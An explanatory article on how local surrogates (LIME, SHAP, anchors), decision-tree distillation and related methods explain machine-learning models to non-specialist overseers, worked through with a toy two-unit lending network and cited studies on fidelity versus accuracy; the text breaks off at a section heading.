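# Local surrogate explanations, principal component diagnostics and decision-tree distillation: what they show non-specialists about an AI model

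## Explaining a model to someone who did not build it

Local surrogate explanations, decision-tree distillation and principal component diagnostics describe machine-learning models that nobody can follow by reading them. They replace the full model, or the many numbers inside it, with something small enough to look at: a short formula that holds near one decision, a tree of yes-or-no questions, or a handful of directions along which the data spread out most. The people who have to check, approve or contest a model's decisions often have no training in machine learning, and these non-specialists may only ever see the small substitute.

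### Who is asking

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) call someone who makes decisions with the help of a machine-learning system an executor. Examples include a judge who consults a risk score before ruling on bail, and a bank official who reviews a model's decision to refuse a loan before it becomes final. The official wants to know why the model refused this applicant and whether the reason is good enough to approve the refusal.

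The applicant also wants to know why, but in order to challenge the decision or find out what to change before trying again. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on a judgment, describes one such dispute, which began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment. The applicant's interests can conflict with the bank's because, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, a lender may fear that applicants who understand the model too well will game it.

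A supervisor at a financial regulator decides whether the bank may use the model at all. An explanation of a single refusal is of little help, because the supervisor needs to know how the model behaves across all applicants and whether it has faults, such as a hidden bias against one group or a tendency to underprice risk. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) likewise say that explanations of single outputs matter more to customers, and explanations of overall behaviour matter more to developers, validators and regulators.

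Roles are only a rough guide, though. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) warns against inferring a person's knowledge from their job. Auditors, for example, might want the case-by-case detail that developers use without having the developers' expertise. It is also not always obvious who holds which role. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient makes the decision when a model recommends a treatment. The answer matters because designers tend to build the explanation for whoever they think is in charge. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) uses the example of a clinician who receives a high-risk alert, and raises the concern that the clinician gets a detailed explanation while the patient gets little or none.

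*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that many systems need no explanation. Nobody needs to know why a machine sorted a letter by its postal code, for example, because mistakes do little harm and engineers have tested the task thoroughly. For loans, knowing that a model is usually right is not enough. A bank can measure how often its model predicts default correctly, but it cannot list in advance every form that unfair treatment might take. An explanation lets a person look for faults that nobody has managed to write a test for.

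### A lender small enough to read

A made-up lender uses a model with two features (input quantities on which the decision depends): income, x1, and debt, x2, both in tens of thousands. The model is a neural network, a program made of many small arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common type, the ReLU unit (short for rectified linear unit), outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the recorded answers.

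The toy lender has two such units, and combines them into a score s:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − 2)

s = h1 − 2·h2

The lender approves the loan if the score s is above 0. The first unit, h1, measures how far income exceeds debt. The second, h2, stays at zero until debt passes 20,000 and then grows, and the network subtracts twice its value from the score. The values of h1 and h2 for a particular applicant are the network's activations.

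An applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 10,000 is written (4, 1). For this applicant, h1 = 4 − 1 = 3, and h2 = 0 because 1 − 2 is negative. The score is 3, so the lender approves. A second applicant, (4, 3), has the same income but a debt of 30,000. Here h1 = 1 and h2 = 1, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1 and the lender refuses.

With the formula, all three overseers can get their answers. The official can see that the penalty for debt above 20,000 led to the second application's rejection, because without it the score would have been 1. The applicant can work out that the lender would have approved the application with an income just above 50,000 or a debt just below 26,700. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that this kind of answer, the smallest change that would reverse the outcome, may suit laypeople best. The supervisor can see that the model penalizes debt more heavily above 20,000,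 and can ask the bank whether it intended that.

Real networks are too large for this. They contain thousands of weights, or billions for large language models, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can follow only about seven rules at once. The toy lender is useful because readers can understand it without any special technique, so they can check any proposed explanation of it against the three lines above.

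A decision tree is a more readable kind of model. The reader starts at the top with a question, usually about a single feature ("is debt above 20,000?"), and follows the branch for the answer to the next question, and so on down to a leaf that holds the decision. Anyone can trace one case through a small tree, but a tree with hundreds of questions is harder to follow.

### Surrogates, and what it means for one to be right

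A surrogate is a simpler model that someone fits to the outputs of the underlying model and studies in its place. A global surrogate should imitate the underlying model over all cases, while a local surrogate only has to imitate it near one case.

In the toy lender, the formula that fits depends on the applicant. Near the applicant (4, 1), the score is exactly x1 − x2, so another 1,000 of debt lowers the score as much as another 1,000 of income raises it. Near (4, 3), both units are active and the score is exactly x1 − 3·x2 + 4, so debt weighs three times as much as income. Each formula is a perfect local surrogate in its own neighbourhood but wrong in the other's, and no single straight-line formula fits everywhere. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the general trade-off. A surrogate that covers fewer cases can be simpler at the same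 level of agreement with the model, or agree better at the same level of simplicity. But it also tells the overseer about fewer cases, so an official who learns that debt counts triple for (4, 3) still doesn't know how much it counts for (4, 1).

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the underlying model on a stated set of cases. Accuracy measures how often a model's outputs match the truth. The two are easy to confuse, and the mistake can be serious. Suppose someone offers the rule "approve if income exceeds debt" as a global surrogate for the toy lender. Suppose also that we know who would repay, although a real lender never finds this out about the people it refuses.

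| Applicant (income, debt) | Score | Lender | Surrogate rule | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 3 | approves | approve | yes |
| (4, 3) | −1 | refuses | approve | yes |
| (6, 3) | 1 | approves | approve | yes |
| (1, 2) | 0 | refuses | refuse | no |

On these four people, the surrogate's accuracy is 100% and the lender's model's is 75%. But the surrogate matches the model's decision for only three of the four, a fidelity of 75%, and the mismatch is in the case that the official has to review. The applicant at (4, 3), on reading the surrogate's rule, would conclude that the lender had made a clerical error. If the surrogate had been tested only on applicants with debts below 20,000, its fidelity would have been 100%. A fidelity figure is therefore close to meaningless without the set of cases it was measured on.

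Craven and Shavlik drew this distinction in 1995 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They defined accuracy as the percentage of test cases that a model classifies correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which a tree and its network agree. On a set of heart-disease records, their network was 84.5% accurate. The tree they extracted from it was 81.8% accurate and had a fidelity of 94.1%, so the two disagreed about roughly one patient in 17. On a set of DNA sequences, the extracted tree matched the correct classification (87.6%) more often than it matched the network (85.7%), the same pattern as in the table above.

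Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a wider gap in the other direction. He trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a straight-line formula, the surrogate, to the network's predictions. He scored each fit by R², where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The surrogate matched the network at 0.92, which most people would call good. Against the real costs, the surrogate scored 0.67, the network 0.87, and a straight-line formula fitted directly to the data 0.78. The surrogate was to be expected to score somewhat lower than the direct fit, because it was not fitted to the real costs. But the gap is large enough to mean that the network's advantage over a simple formula lay almost entirely in the part the surrogate left out.

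Eshbaugh also tested distribution shift, where the cases a model is used on differ from those it was fitted on. He trained on California housing data from the middle 80% of incomes and tested on the extremes. In the highest tenth of incomes, fidelity, which measures how closely the surrogate tracks the network, stayed at about 0.65. Yet the surrogate went from predicting prices worse than the network to predicting them better, because the network had got worse at the task. These are small networks on public datasets, so the particular numbers won't carry over to a bank's model, but a supervisor there would still be unable to tell from a fidelity score alone whether the underlying model is any good.

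### Three techniques and the access they require

The standard method for fitting a local surrogate is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It runs the model on many altered versions of a case and fits a simple formula to the results, to show which features pushed the decision and in which direction. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the student is a decision tree, it shows roughly what rules the teacher follows. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most, and so shows the main patterns of difference among cases or among a network's internal responses to them.

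LIME and tree distillation require only the model's outputs. Anyone who can submit made-up applicants to the toy lender and read the scores can use both methods without knowing that h1 and h2 exist. Craven and Shavlik stressed this as an advantage, because their method works on any model that can be queried. Principal component analysis of the input data does not involve the model. To apply it to the network's activations, an analyst needs access to the network's internals to record h1 and h2 for each applicant, which an outside supervisor can get only if the bank cooperates. The applicant typically has neither kind of access and depends on what the bank provides.

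Readers need to be told what each of these outputs means. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an explanation is a statistic. It summarises a complicated function much as an average summarises a dataset, and it is useful only when it is clear which question it answers. They think many popular methods fail that standard. Several are presented as showing which features are "important", but they give very different answers for the same prediction, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Even scientists routinely misread far simpler statistics, such as p-values.

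Researchers disagree about what non-specialists need. *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026) notes that LIME and similar methods were intended for experts, and proposes to reach everyone else with better presentation, through narrative and interaction. Bordt and colleagues argue, in effect, that reading statistics takes some expertise and that the field should admit it. Better presentation surely helps when a number has a clear meaning, but it is hard to see how it could help when the number has none, and a good story might make that problem harder to notice.

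### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs give the firmest but narrowest results about these techniques. A proof covers every model that meets its assumptions, including models that nobody has built yet, but it does not establish whether a given bank's model meets them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that the same explanation can be informative or worthless depending on what the official already knows about the model. If the official knows that the lender uses one straight-line formula for everybody, the weight of debt at (4, 3) is also its weight for all other applicants, but an official who knows nothing about the model learns the weight only at that point.

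Researchers can also test a technique against a known answer. They build or choose a model whose workings they understand, as with the toy lender, run the technique on it, and check the result against what they know. A technique that misdescribes a model of two units deserves little trust on a model of millions, so failure is strong evidence against it. Success is weaker evidence, since real models may differ from the test model in ways that matter. Fidelity measurements on real data show how well a surrogate imitates its model on the chosen cases. They involve no human reader, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most appropriate once experiments have shown that people can use that type of surrogate.

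Experiments with readers can establish whether an explanation helps people do something. In one common design, people see an explanation and a new case and predict what the model will output. In another, they say what change would reverse the output. Ordinary volunteers can do these tasks, so the experiments are cheap to run. Doshi-Velez and Kim rank experiments with real users on their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, as the most direct evidence, but these are also the most expensive. In any of these experiments, a reader can still be confident, quick and wrong if the explanation is unfaithful to the model, so the results have to be read alongside the fidelity tests.

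Finally, records of use in lending and other regulated decisions show what overseers receive and what institutions accept as an explanation. These records seldom include a check of the explanation against the model, but they do cover conditions that laboratory studies leave out, such as training, time pressure and the authority to overturn a decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) says in a checklist on human intervention that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on how organisations design it and carry it out. If an official has no power to act on an explanation, even a faithful one will not change the outcome for the applicant.

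## How a local surrogate explanation is computed

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain single predictions of any model that returns a number for an input. The method has six steps:

1. Choose an interpretable representation, which describes the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a letter. The model itself may use quite different features.
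2. Perturb the case by making thousands of altered copies, with some parts removed or changed.
3. Query the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a simple formula to the recorded outputs, usually a sum with one coefficient for each part, so that errors on the closest copies count most.
6. Report the coefficients. In the paper's opening illustration, a doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards a prediction of flu and "no fatigue" counted against it.

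Ribeiro and colleagues write the choice of formula as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the case, f is the underlying model, G is the family of simple models that LIME may choose from, and g is one candidate. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f on the copies, π_x gives each copy its weight, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. "Argmin" means the g that makes the total smallest, and ξ(x), that g, is the explanation. In the usual version,

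L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the copies. Each copy appears as z, the form the model reads, and as z′, a list of ones and zeros that marks which parts of the original are kept. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. The weight is 1 for a copy identical to the original, 0.37 for a copy at distance σ, and 0.02 at twice that distance.

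For a straight-line formula, Ω rules out any candidate with more than K non-zero coefficients. Trying every combination of K parts would take too long, so LIME first picks K parts with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. The choice of K depends on how many parts the reader is willing to consider. If a credit model uses forty features and K is six, the explanation leaves out at least thirty-four of them, even if the omitted features together matter a great deal.

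### How near is near

The toy lender refused the applicant at (4, 3) with a score of −1. Near that point the score has a slope of +1 for income and −3 for debt. Suppose LIME holds income at 4 and tries debts of 1, 2 and 3. The lender returns scores of 3, 2 and −1. If the three copies count equally, the best-fitting line has a slope of −2, but the lender's own slope over this range is −1 up to a debt of 2 (20,000) and −3 above it.

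The figure of two points per 10,000 is a fair average, since the score drops four points over 20,000 of debt, but it is a poor guide for the applicant. At that rate, the applicant would seem to need to repay 5,000 to raise the score from −1 to above zero, when a little over 3,300 is enough.

A narrower neighbourhood brings the fitted slope closer to the true one. The table uses the weighting formula above, with distance and width in tens of thousands.

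| Width σ | Weight of debt 1 | Weight of debt 2 | Weight of debt 3 | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1 | −2.2 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1 | −2.8 |
| 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.02 | 1 | −3.0 |

The width can also be too small. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain one prediction of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on data about wines. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. The zeros arise because LIME makes its copies first and weights them afterwards. At a very small width, nearly all the weight falls on the original case, and a single point does not determine a slope. LIME's standard software also applies a slight penalty to large coefficients, which normally makes no difference but can flatten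 the line when the other copies have almost no weight.

To fix this, Gaudel and colleagues draw the copies at distances that match the chosen width and count them equally. For the toy lender, debts of 29,000 and 31,000 give scores of −0.7 and −1.3, which is a slope of −3 per 10,000 of debt. Gaudel and colleagues show that as the width shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's true slopes at the case, if those slopes exist. A random forest's output is flat between steps, so a sufficiently local explanation of it gives every feature a coefficient of zero, which they concede is correct but useless.

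No single width suits every model, and an official who receives a coefficient without the width can't tell what range of cases it describes. The width also affects the size of the coefficients. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) warns that an unlucky choice of width can set the coefficient of an important feature to zero, so that the feature drops out of the explanation.

### Tables, text and images

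The example above used raw amounts of debt. LIME's standard software for tables groups values into bins instead, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes in detail. The software uses a sample of data to split each feature into four bins with equal numbers of people. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. By default it makes 5,000 copies. The formula then uses only whether each value in a copy falls in the same bin as the applicant's value. The reader sees a bar chart with rows such as "debt between 25,000 and 35,000", coloured green for a positive influence and red for a negative one.

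Suppose past applicants to the toy lender had incomes of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and debts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in equal numbers, so that each bin holds a single value. For the applicant at (4, 3), this version of LIME gives the debt bin a coefficient of about −1.3 and the income bin about −1.6. The income coefficient now compares copies in the applicant's income bin with copies in the other three bins, rather than giving a slope. It is negative, even though extra income never lowers the lender's score, because two of those three bins hold higher incomes. The chart therefore shows the applicant that made-up applicants with a similar income scored about 1.6 lower, on average, than those with other incomes. It does not show how another 10,000 of income would change the score.

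The explanation is also only loosely local. With the default width that Garreau and von Luxburg report, a copy that shares none of the applicant's bins still has about half the weight of one that shares all of them, regardless of the number of features. Two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random differences in the copies, but a small change that moves an applicant into the next bin can completely alter the explanation. The software also draws each feature separately, so it combines incomes and debts at random even if they rise together among real borrowers.

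For text, the parts are words, and a copy is the original with some words missing. Pastor's lecture *Local surrogate interpretable model* uses the phrase "Welcome to the Explainable and Trustworthy AI Course". One copy is "Welcome to and Course", for which the imagined model returns a probability of 0.8. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) note in *Which LIME should I trust?*, their survey of LIME's many variants, that some versions replace each missing word with a placeholder. The reader sees the original text with the influential words highlighted.

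A highlighted word can expose a model's fault to someone who knows nothing about machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of test messages. For one message, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The highlight suggests that deleting the word from this message tends to lower the model's probability of "atheism". It doesn't show whether the model relies on the word in other messages, but the training data helped to answer that question here.

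For images, the software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and covers some of them in each copy, usually with grey or the patch's average colour. The reader then sees the picture with only the most influential patches visible. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), when the width is large, a patch's coefficient is proportional to the difference between the model's average output when the patch is visible and its average output over all copies.

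That average depends on how LIME hides the other patches. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, split a photograph of a dog into 11 patches. A neural network had labelled the photograph "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they covered all but one patch with average colours, the probability was still 77%, partly because the outlines of the dog showed through. When they used solid black instead, the network's top two labels were Siberian husky and chihuahua. No selection of visible patches can explain a pattern that doesn't correspond to any patch. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

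### SHAP: dividing the score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also gives one number per feature, but its numbers must add up to the prediction. This rule comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are features and the winnings are the model's output.

The calculation needs a value v(S) for every set of features S. This is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the remaining features take values from other people. The number for feature i is then

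φ_i = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features and |S| is how many of them S contains. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature i joins the set. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. In other words, SHAP reveals the applicant's features one at a time, notes how far each moves the average, and averages over every order.

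The sixteen combinations of income and debt from the previous example have an average score of 1.19. Revealing that the applicant's income is 4 lowers the average to 0, and then revealing the debt lowers it to −1. In the other order, the debt lowers the average from 1.19 to 0.25, and the income lowers it to −1. Averaging each feature's changes over the two orders gives −1.22 for income and −0.97 for debt, and 1.19 − 1.22 − 0.97 = −1, the applicant's score.

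A reader typically sees this as a row of bars that lead from the average to the prediction. The bars support the statement "compared with an average score of 1.19, your income lowered the score by 1.22 and your debt lowered it by 0.97". As with LIME's bins, the minus sign on income means that this income is low by comparison, and the applicant can't use −0.97 to work out how much debt to repay. For example, if a model has a straight-line formula and its features are independent of each other, the SHAP number for a feature is the model's weight for that feature multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average. Someone with exactly average debt therefore gets a zero for debt, however large its weight.

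The explanation depends on the comparison group as much as on the model. If the bank compares the applicant only with the approved applicant at (4, 1), income gets 0 and debt gets −4. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind involves such choices, and that anyone who reports the numbers should report the choices too. For SHAP, they stress the choice of what it means for a feature to be absent. If debt is absent, the software can fill it in from all applicants or only from those with similar incomes, and the two methods agree in general only when income and debt are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way but often assume independence to compute it.

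Their case for SHAP rests on three properties. The numbers sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. Lundberg and Lee show that, once v is fixed, only one set of numbers satisfies all three. They also show that LIME's regression can produce these numbers if each copy with |z′| features present gets the weight

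(M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many features. The weight is infinite when no feature or every feature is present, which forces the formula to match the average and the prediction exactly. With four features, the weight is 0.25 for a copy with one or three present and 0.125 for a copy with two. LIME's weights, by contrast, fall steadily as more features go missing. In the toy case, SHAP's regression returns the same −1.22 and −0.97 as the calculation by orderings.

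The choice of weighting affects the explanation because the two weightings divide non-linear effects among features differently, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) illustrates. The regression form is useful because it can be fitted to a sample of the feature sets, whose number doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes how to estimate each feature's contribution from such a sample.

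### Anchors: a rule with a stated reach

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, later criticised it in *Anchors* (2018) for leaving readers to guess which inputs an explanation applies to. Their example is a review containing "not bad", for which LIME gives "not" a positive influence. A reader might expect "not" to have the same influence in a review containing "not good", where its influence is negative.

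Ribeiro and colleagues' alternative is an if-then rule, called an anchor, that is true of the case and almost guarantees the model's decision. A rule's precision is the share of cases meeting it for which the model makes the same decision as in the original case. Its coverage is the share of all cases that meet it. The method looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach a precision threshold, which the researchers set at 95%.

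The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Seven of the toy lender's sixteen combinations lead to refusal, so the empty rule has a precision of 44%. Adding "income at most 40,000" alone would raise precision to 63%, and adding "debt at least 30,000" alone would raise it to 75%, so the search keeps the debt condition. Adding the income condition as well raises precision to 100%, with a coverage of 25%. The official would read, "If debt is at least 30,000 and income is at most 40,000, the lender refuses." This rule always holds, because no such applicant can score above −1 under the lender's formula.

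A real model has too many combinations to check them all, so the method queries the model on sampled cases until it can establish, with a small chosen risk of error, that the precision is high enough. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts whether loans on the Lending Club website will go bad. One anchor was a FICO score (a common US credit score) of 649 or less. Another predicted a good loan for scores from 649 to 699 and loan amounts from $5,400 to $10,000.

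An anchor is easier to apply than a list of coefficients, but it covers only people who meet its conditions. The rule above cannot tell us whether the lender would approve someone with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 25,000. In another of the paper's examples, a model predicted that a released prisoner would be re-arrested, and the anchor included being male, black and unmarried and having one to five prior convictions. The authors conclude that it would be unfair to use this model for bail decisions. The anchor is a good reason to investigate the model, but it does not by itself establish what the model would predict for a white man with the same record.

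The percentages refer to generated cases. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features named in the rule and take the other values together from a real record, which gives more realistic cases than LIME, where each feature is drawn separately. For text they replace words with similar ones, and for images they paste other pictures over the hidden patches. A rule with 95% precision on such images may not be as precise on the photographs people submit.

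### Trees as local surrogates

A local surrogate can also be a small decision tree. On the toy lender's three copies, with income at 4 and debts of 1, 2 and 3, the best one-question tree tests whether debt is above 25,000. It predicts a score of −1 if so and 2.5 if not. This fits the three scores slightly better than the equally weighted line, and it suggests bringing the debt down to 25,000. That would work, but the lender's actual cut-off at this income is just under 26,700. The tree's threshold is halfway between two copies because the tree has no information about the scores in between.

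*LIMETREE* (2025), the later version of Sokol and Flach's paper, uses one tree to estimate the probabilities of several outcomes at once. LIME needs a separate formula for each outcome, and these formulas may conflict. If a bank's model can approve, refuse or refer an application, a single tree shows how each change to the application affects all three probabilities. LIMETREE makes copies, runs them through the model and weights them as LIME does, then adds questions to the tree until the tree's error falls below a chosen level. It measures complexity, Ω, as the tree's depth or number of leaves relative to the largest possible tree. A reader can use the tree to find a rule, the answer to a what-if question, or a change that would reverse the outcome.

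One variant also corrects the leaves. Among the copies that reach each leaf, it finds the one with the fewest parts removed, queries the model on it and writes the model's answer into the leaf. The rules and reversals read from the tree then match the model exactly for those copies. This works for text and images, where each pattern of missing parts corresponds to exactly one altered text or image. It fails for binned tables, because many different debts fall into one bin. For an image split into ten patches, a tree that matches the model on every copy may need 1,024 leaves, one for each pattern of missing patches.

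*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a tree's questions have abrupt cutoffs. Its method, NDT-LIME, first fits an ordinary tree to the weighted copies, then rewrites it as a small neural network with the same questions and leaves. The network replaces each sharp yes or no with a smooth curve, so that a debt just above the threshold counts as only slightly above it. The method then adjusts the thresholds and leaf values together to reduce the weighted error against the underlying model. On seven of the eight datasets tested, the resulting network followed the model more closely than a straight line or an ordinary tree did.

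The reader receives either a list of feature importances or a rule taken from a path through the tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos maintain that the smooth questions do not make the path harder to interpret. However, when an applicant is near a threshold, leaves on both sides contribute to the surrogate's output, and a rule that follows a single path omits some of them. So even when the surrogate closely matches the model, the rule may not match either of them as closely.

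## How a neural network is turned into a decision tree

A tree fitted around one applicant gives a supervisor very little information about the others. To build a tree that covers everyone, an analyst can either imitate the network or convert it. To imitate it, the analyst gives a tree-growing program many cases with the network's answers, and the program looks for questions that reproduce those answers. The resulting tree can be small enough to read, but it may disagree with the network on cases that nobody tried. To convert the network, the analyst uses its weights to rewrite its arithmetic as a tree. A complete conversion gives the network's output for every input, but it is often huge and its questions are harder to read. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) follows an older convention and calls imitation "pedagogical" and methods that work from the weights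 "decompositional".

### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

The simplest way to imitate the network with a tree requires no special software. The analyst takes a table of past applicants, replaces the repayment column with the network's decisions, and runs an ordinary tree-growing program such as CART. The program tries every question about a single feature, keeps the one that best separates approvals from refusals, and repeats the search within each branch.

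Suppose the table holds four applicants to the toy lender: (2, 1), (6, 1), (4, 3) and (8, 3). The lender refuses only (4, 3). Two different trees reproduce this:

- Tree A approves if debt is 20,000 or less, and otherwise only if income is above 60,000.
- Tree B approves if income is above 50,000, and otherwise only if debt is 20,000 or less.

Both trees have a fidelity of 100% on the table. Every threshold lies halfway between two applicants, which is where such programs normally put it, and the two opening questions separate the four cases equally well. The program's choice between A and B therefore comes down to an arbitrary tie-break. On other applicants, the trees part ways:

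| Applicant (income, debt) | Score | Network | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5.5, 3) | 0.5 | approves | refuses | approves |
| (6, 4) | −2 | refuses | refuses | approves |
| (1, 2) | 0 | refuses | approves | approves |

The difference matters to the applicant at (4, 3), who would conclude from tree A that approval takes an income above 60,000 and from tree B that it takes one above 50,000. Tree B happens to be right at this level of debt, but it would also approve someone who earns 50,001 and owes 40,000, and that person needs an income above 80,000. The official could not have learned any of this from the original four rows.

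### Asking the network for more answers

More of the network's decisions would have revealed the flaws in both trees, and collecting them takes almost no effort. The network can produce a decision immediately for any applicant, real or invented, whereas recorded outcomes are scarce because a lender has to wait years to learn who repays.

TREPAN, the program Craven and Shavlik used to extract their trees in 1995, uses this. An ordinary tree-growing program divides its data at every question, so it chooses the lower questions from very few cases. In the heart-disease data, which covered 303 patients, four even splits would leave about 19 patients at each node. TREPAN adds invented cases at each node until there are at least 1,000, and only then chooses a question. If the path to a node includes "debt above 20,000", the program invents loan applicants with debts above 20,000 and records the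 network's decision on each. The extra cases help the tree match the network more closely, but they contain no new information about who repays.

TREPAN also chooses where to grow next. It gives each unfinished node n a priority

f(n) = reach(n) · (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the estimated agreement between tree and network on those cases. A node that 40% of applicants reach, with a fidelity of 95%, has a priority of 0.02. One that only 10% reach, with a fidelity of 60%, has a priority of 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. A node becomes a permanent leaf once the program is confident that the network gives nearly all cases there the same answer. The analyst can also cap the tree's size, and Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 questions.

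Some of these questions combine several conditions. TREPAN starts with the best single condition, then looks for an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of the following hold: debt above 20,000, income below 40,000, a missed payment last year". This can replace several layers of simple questions, but the reader has to keep all the conditions in mind at once.

TREPAN invents cases by drawing each feature's value separately, as LIME's software for tables does, so the tree may use some of its 15 questions to imitate how the network treats people who do not exist. An analyst who has a file of real applications, including refused ones, can avoid this by having the network label those instead.

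### Soft labels and soft trees

A label of "approve" or "refuse" does not show how close the decision was. Suppose the toy lender converts its score s into a probability of approval with the logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The applicant at (6, 3) has a score of 1 and gets 73%, and the applicant at (8, 3) has a score of 3 and gets 95%. Both have the same hard label, but a student trained on the probabilities (soft labels) also learns that the lender came closer to refusing the first.

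Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, trace this idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who trained small models on the predictions of large ensembles in 2006, and to Hinton and colleagues, who added a "temperature" in 2015. Dividing all scores by a temperature T above 1 before converting them pulls the probabilities closer together, which makes small differences among the unlikely answers easier to learn. The student then minimises

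L = α · T² · KL(teacher, student) + (1 − α) · CE(truth, student)

KL measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's, CE measures the student's error against the recorded outcomes, and α sets the balance between them. The factor T² keeps the teacher's influence on the same scale when the temperature changes.

An overseer should ask what value of α was used. At α = 1 the student learns only from the teacher. At lower values it also learns from the recorded outcomes, which pull it away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong. This helps accuracy but makes the student a less faithful explanation of the teacher. Suh and Jha wanted accuracy, and their student is a network of logic gates that people can inspect directly. On some of their 20 datasets it became more accurate than its teacher, which is only possible if the two disagree on some cases.

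Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, changed the tree as well as the labels. An ordinary tree sends each case down one branch. In a soft tree, question i sends the case to the right with probability

p_i(x) = σ(β · (x·w_i + b_i))

Here x·w_i is a weighted sum of all the features, b_i is a constant added to it, and β controls how sharply the probability of going right rises with the total. In the toy lender example, suppose a question has weights of −1 on income and 3 on debt and a constant of −4, and going right leads towards refusal. For the applicant at (4, 3), the total is −4 + 9 − 4 = 1, so the probability of going right is 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. For (5.5, 3), the total is −0.5, and the probabilities are 38% and 8%.

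Each leaf holds a fixed list of probabilities for the possible answers. Because every question is a smooth function of its weights, the program can fix the tree's size in advance and adjust all the questions and leaves together, as in training a neural network. A penalty stops a question from sending nearly every case the same way. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf. The tree can answer with the most probable leaf or with an average over all leaves. Frosst and Hinton found the average slightly more accurate, but explaining it would involve every question in the tree, so they used the most probable leaf.

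Frosst and Hinton trained a tree with eight levels to read handwritten digits, using a mixture of the true labels and a neural network's predictions. The tree classified 96.76% of test images correctly, compared with 94.45% for a tree of the same kind trained only on the true labels and 99.21% for the network. They intended the tree to replace the network and work "in a completely different way", so the path an image takes through the tree explains the tree's answer, not the network's.

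A reader can view each question's weights as a picture. Near the bottom of one smaller tree, a question that separates the digits 3 and 8 has most of its weight in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The weights in a credit model don't form a picture. If the model uses forty features, each question is a sum of forty weighted terms, and an official who follows a path through eight levels has to interpret eight of these sums.

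### When one decision leads to the next

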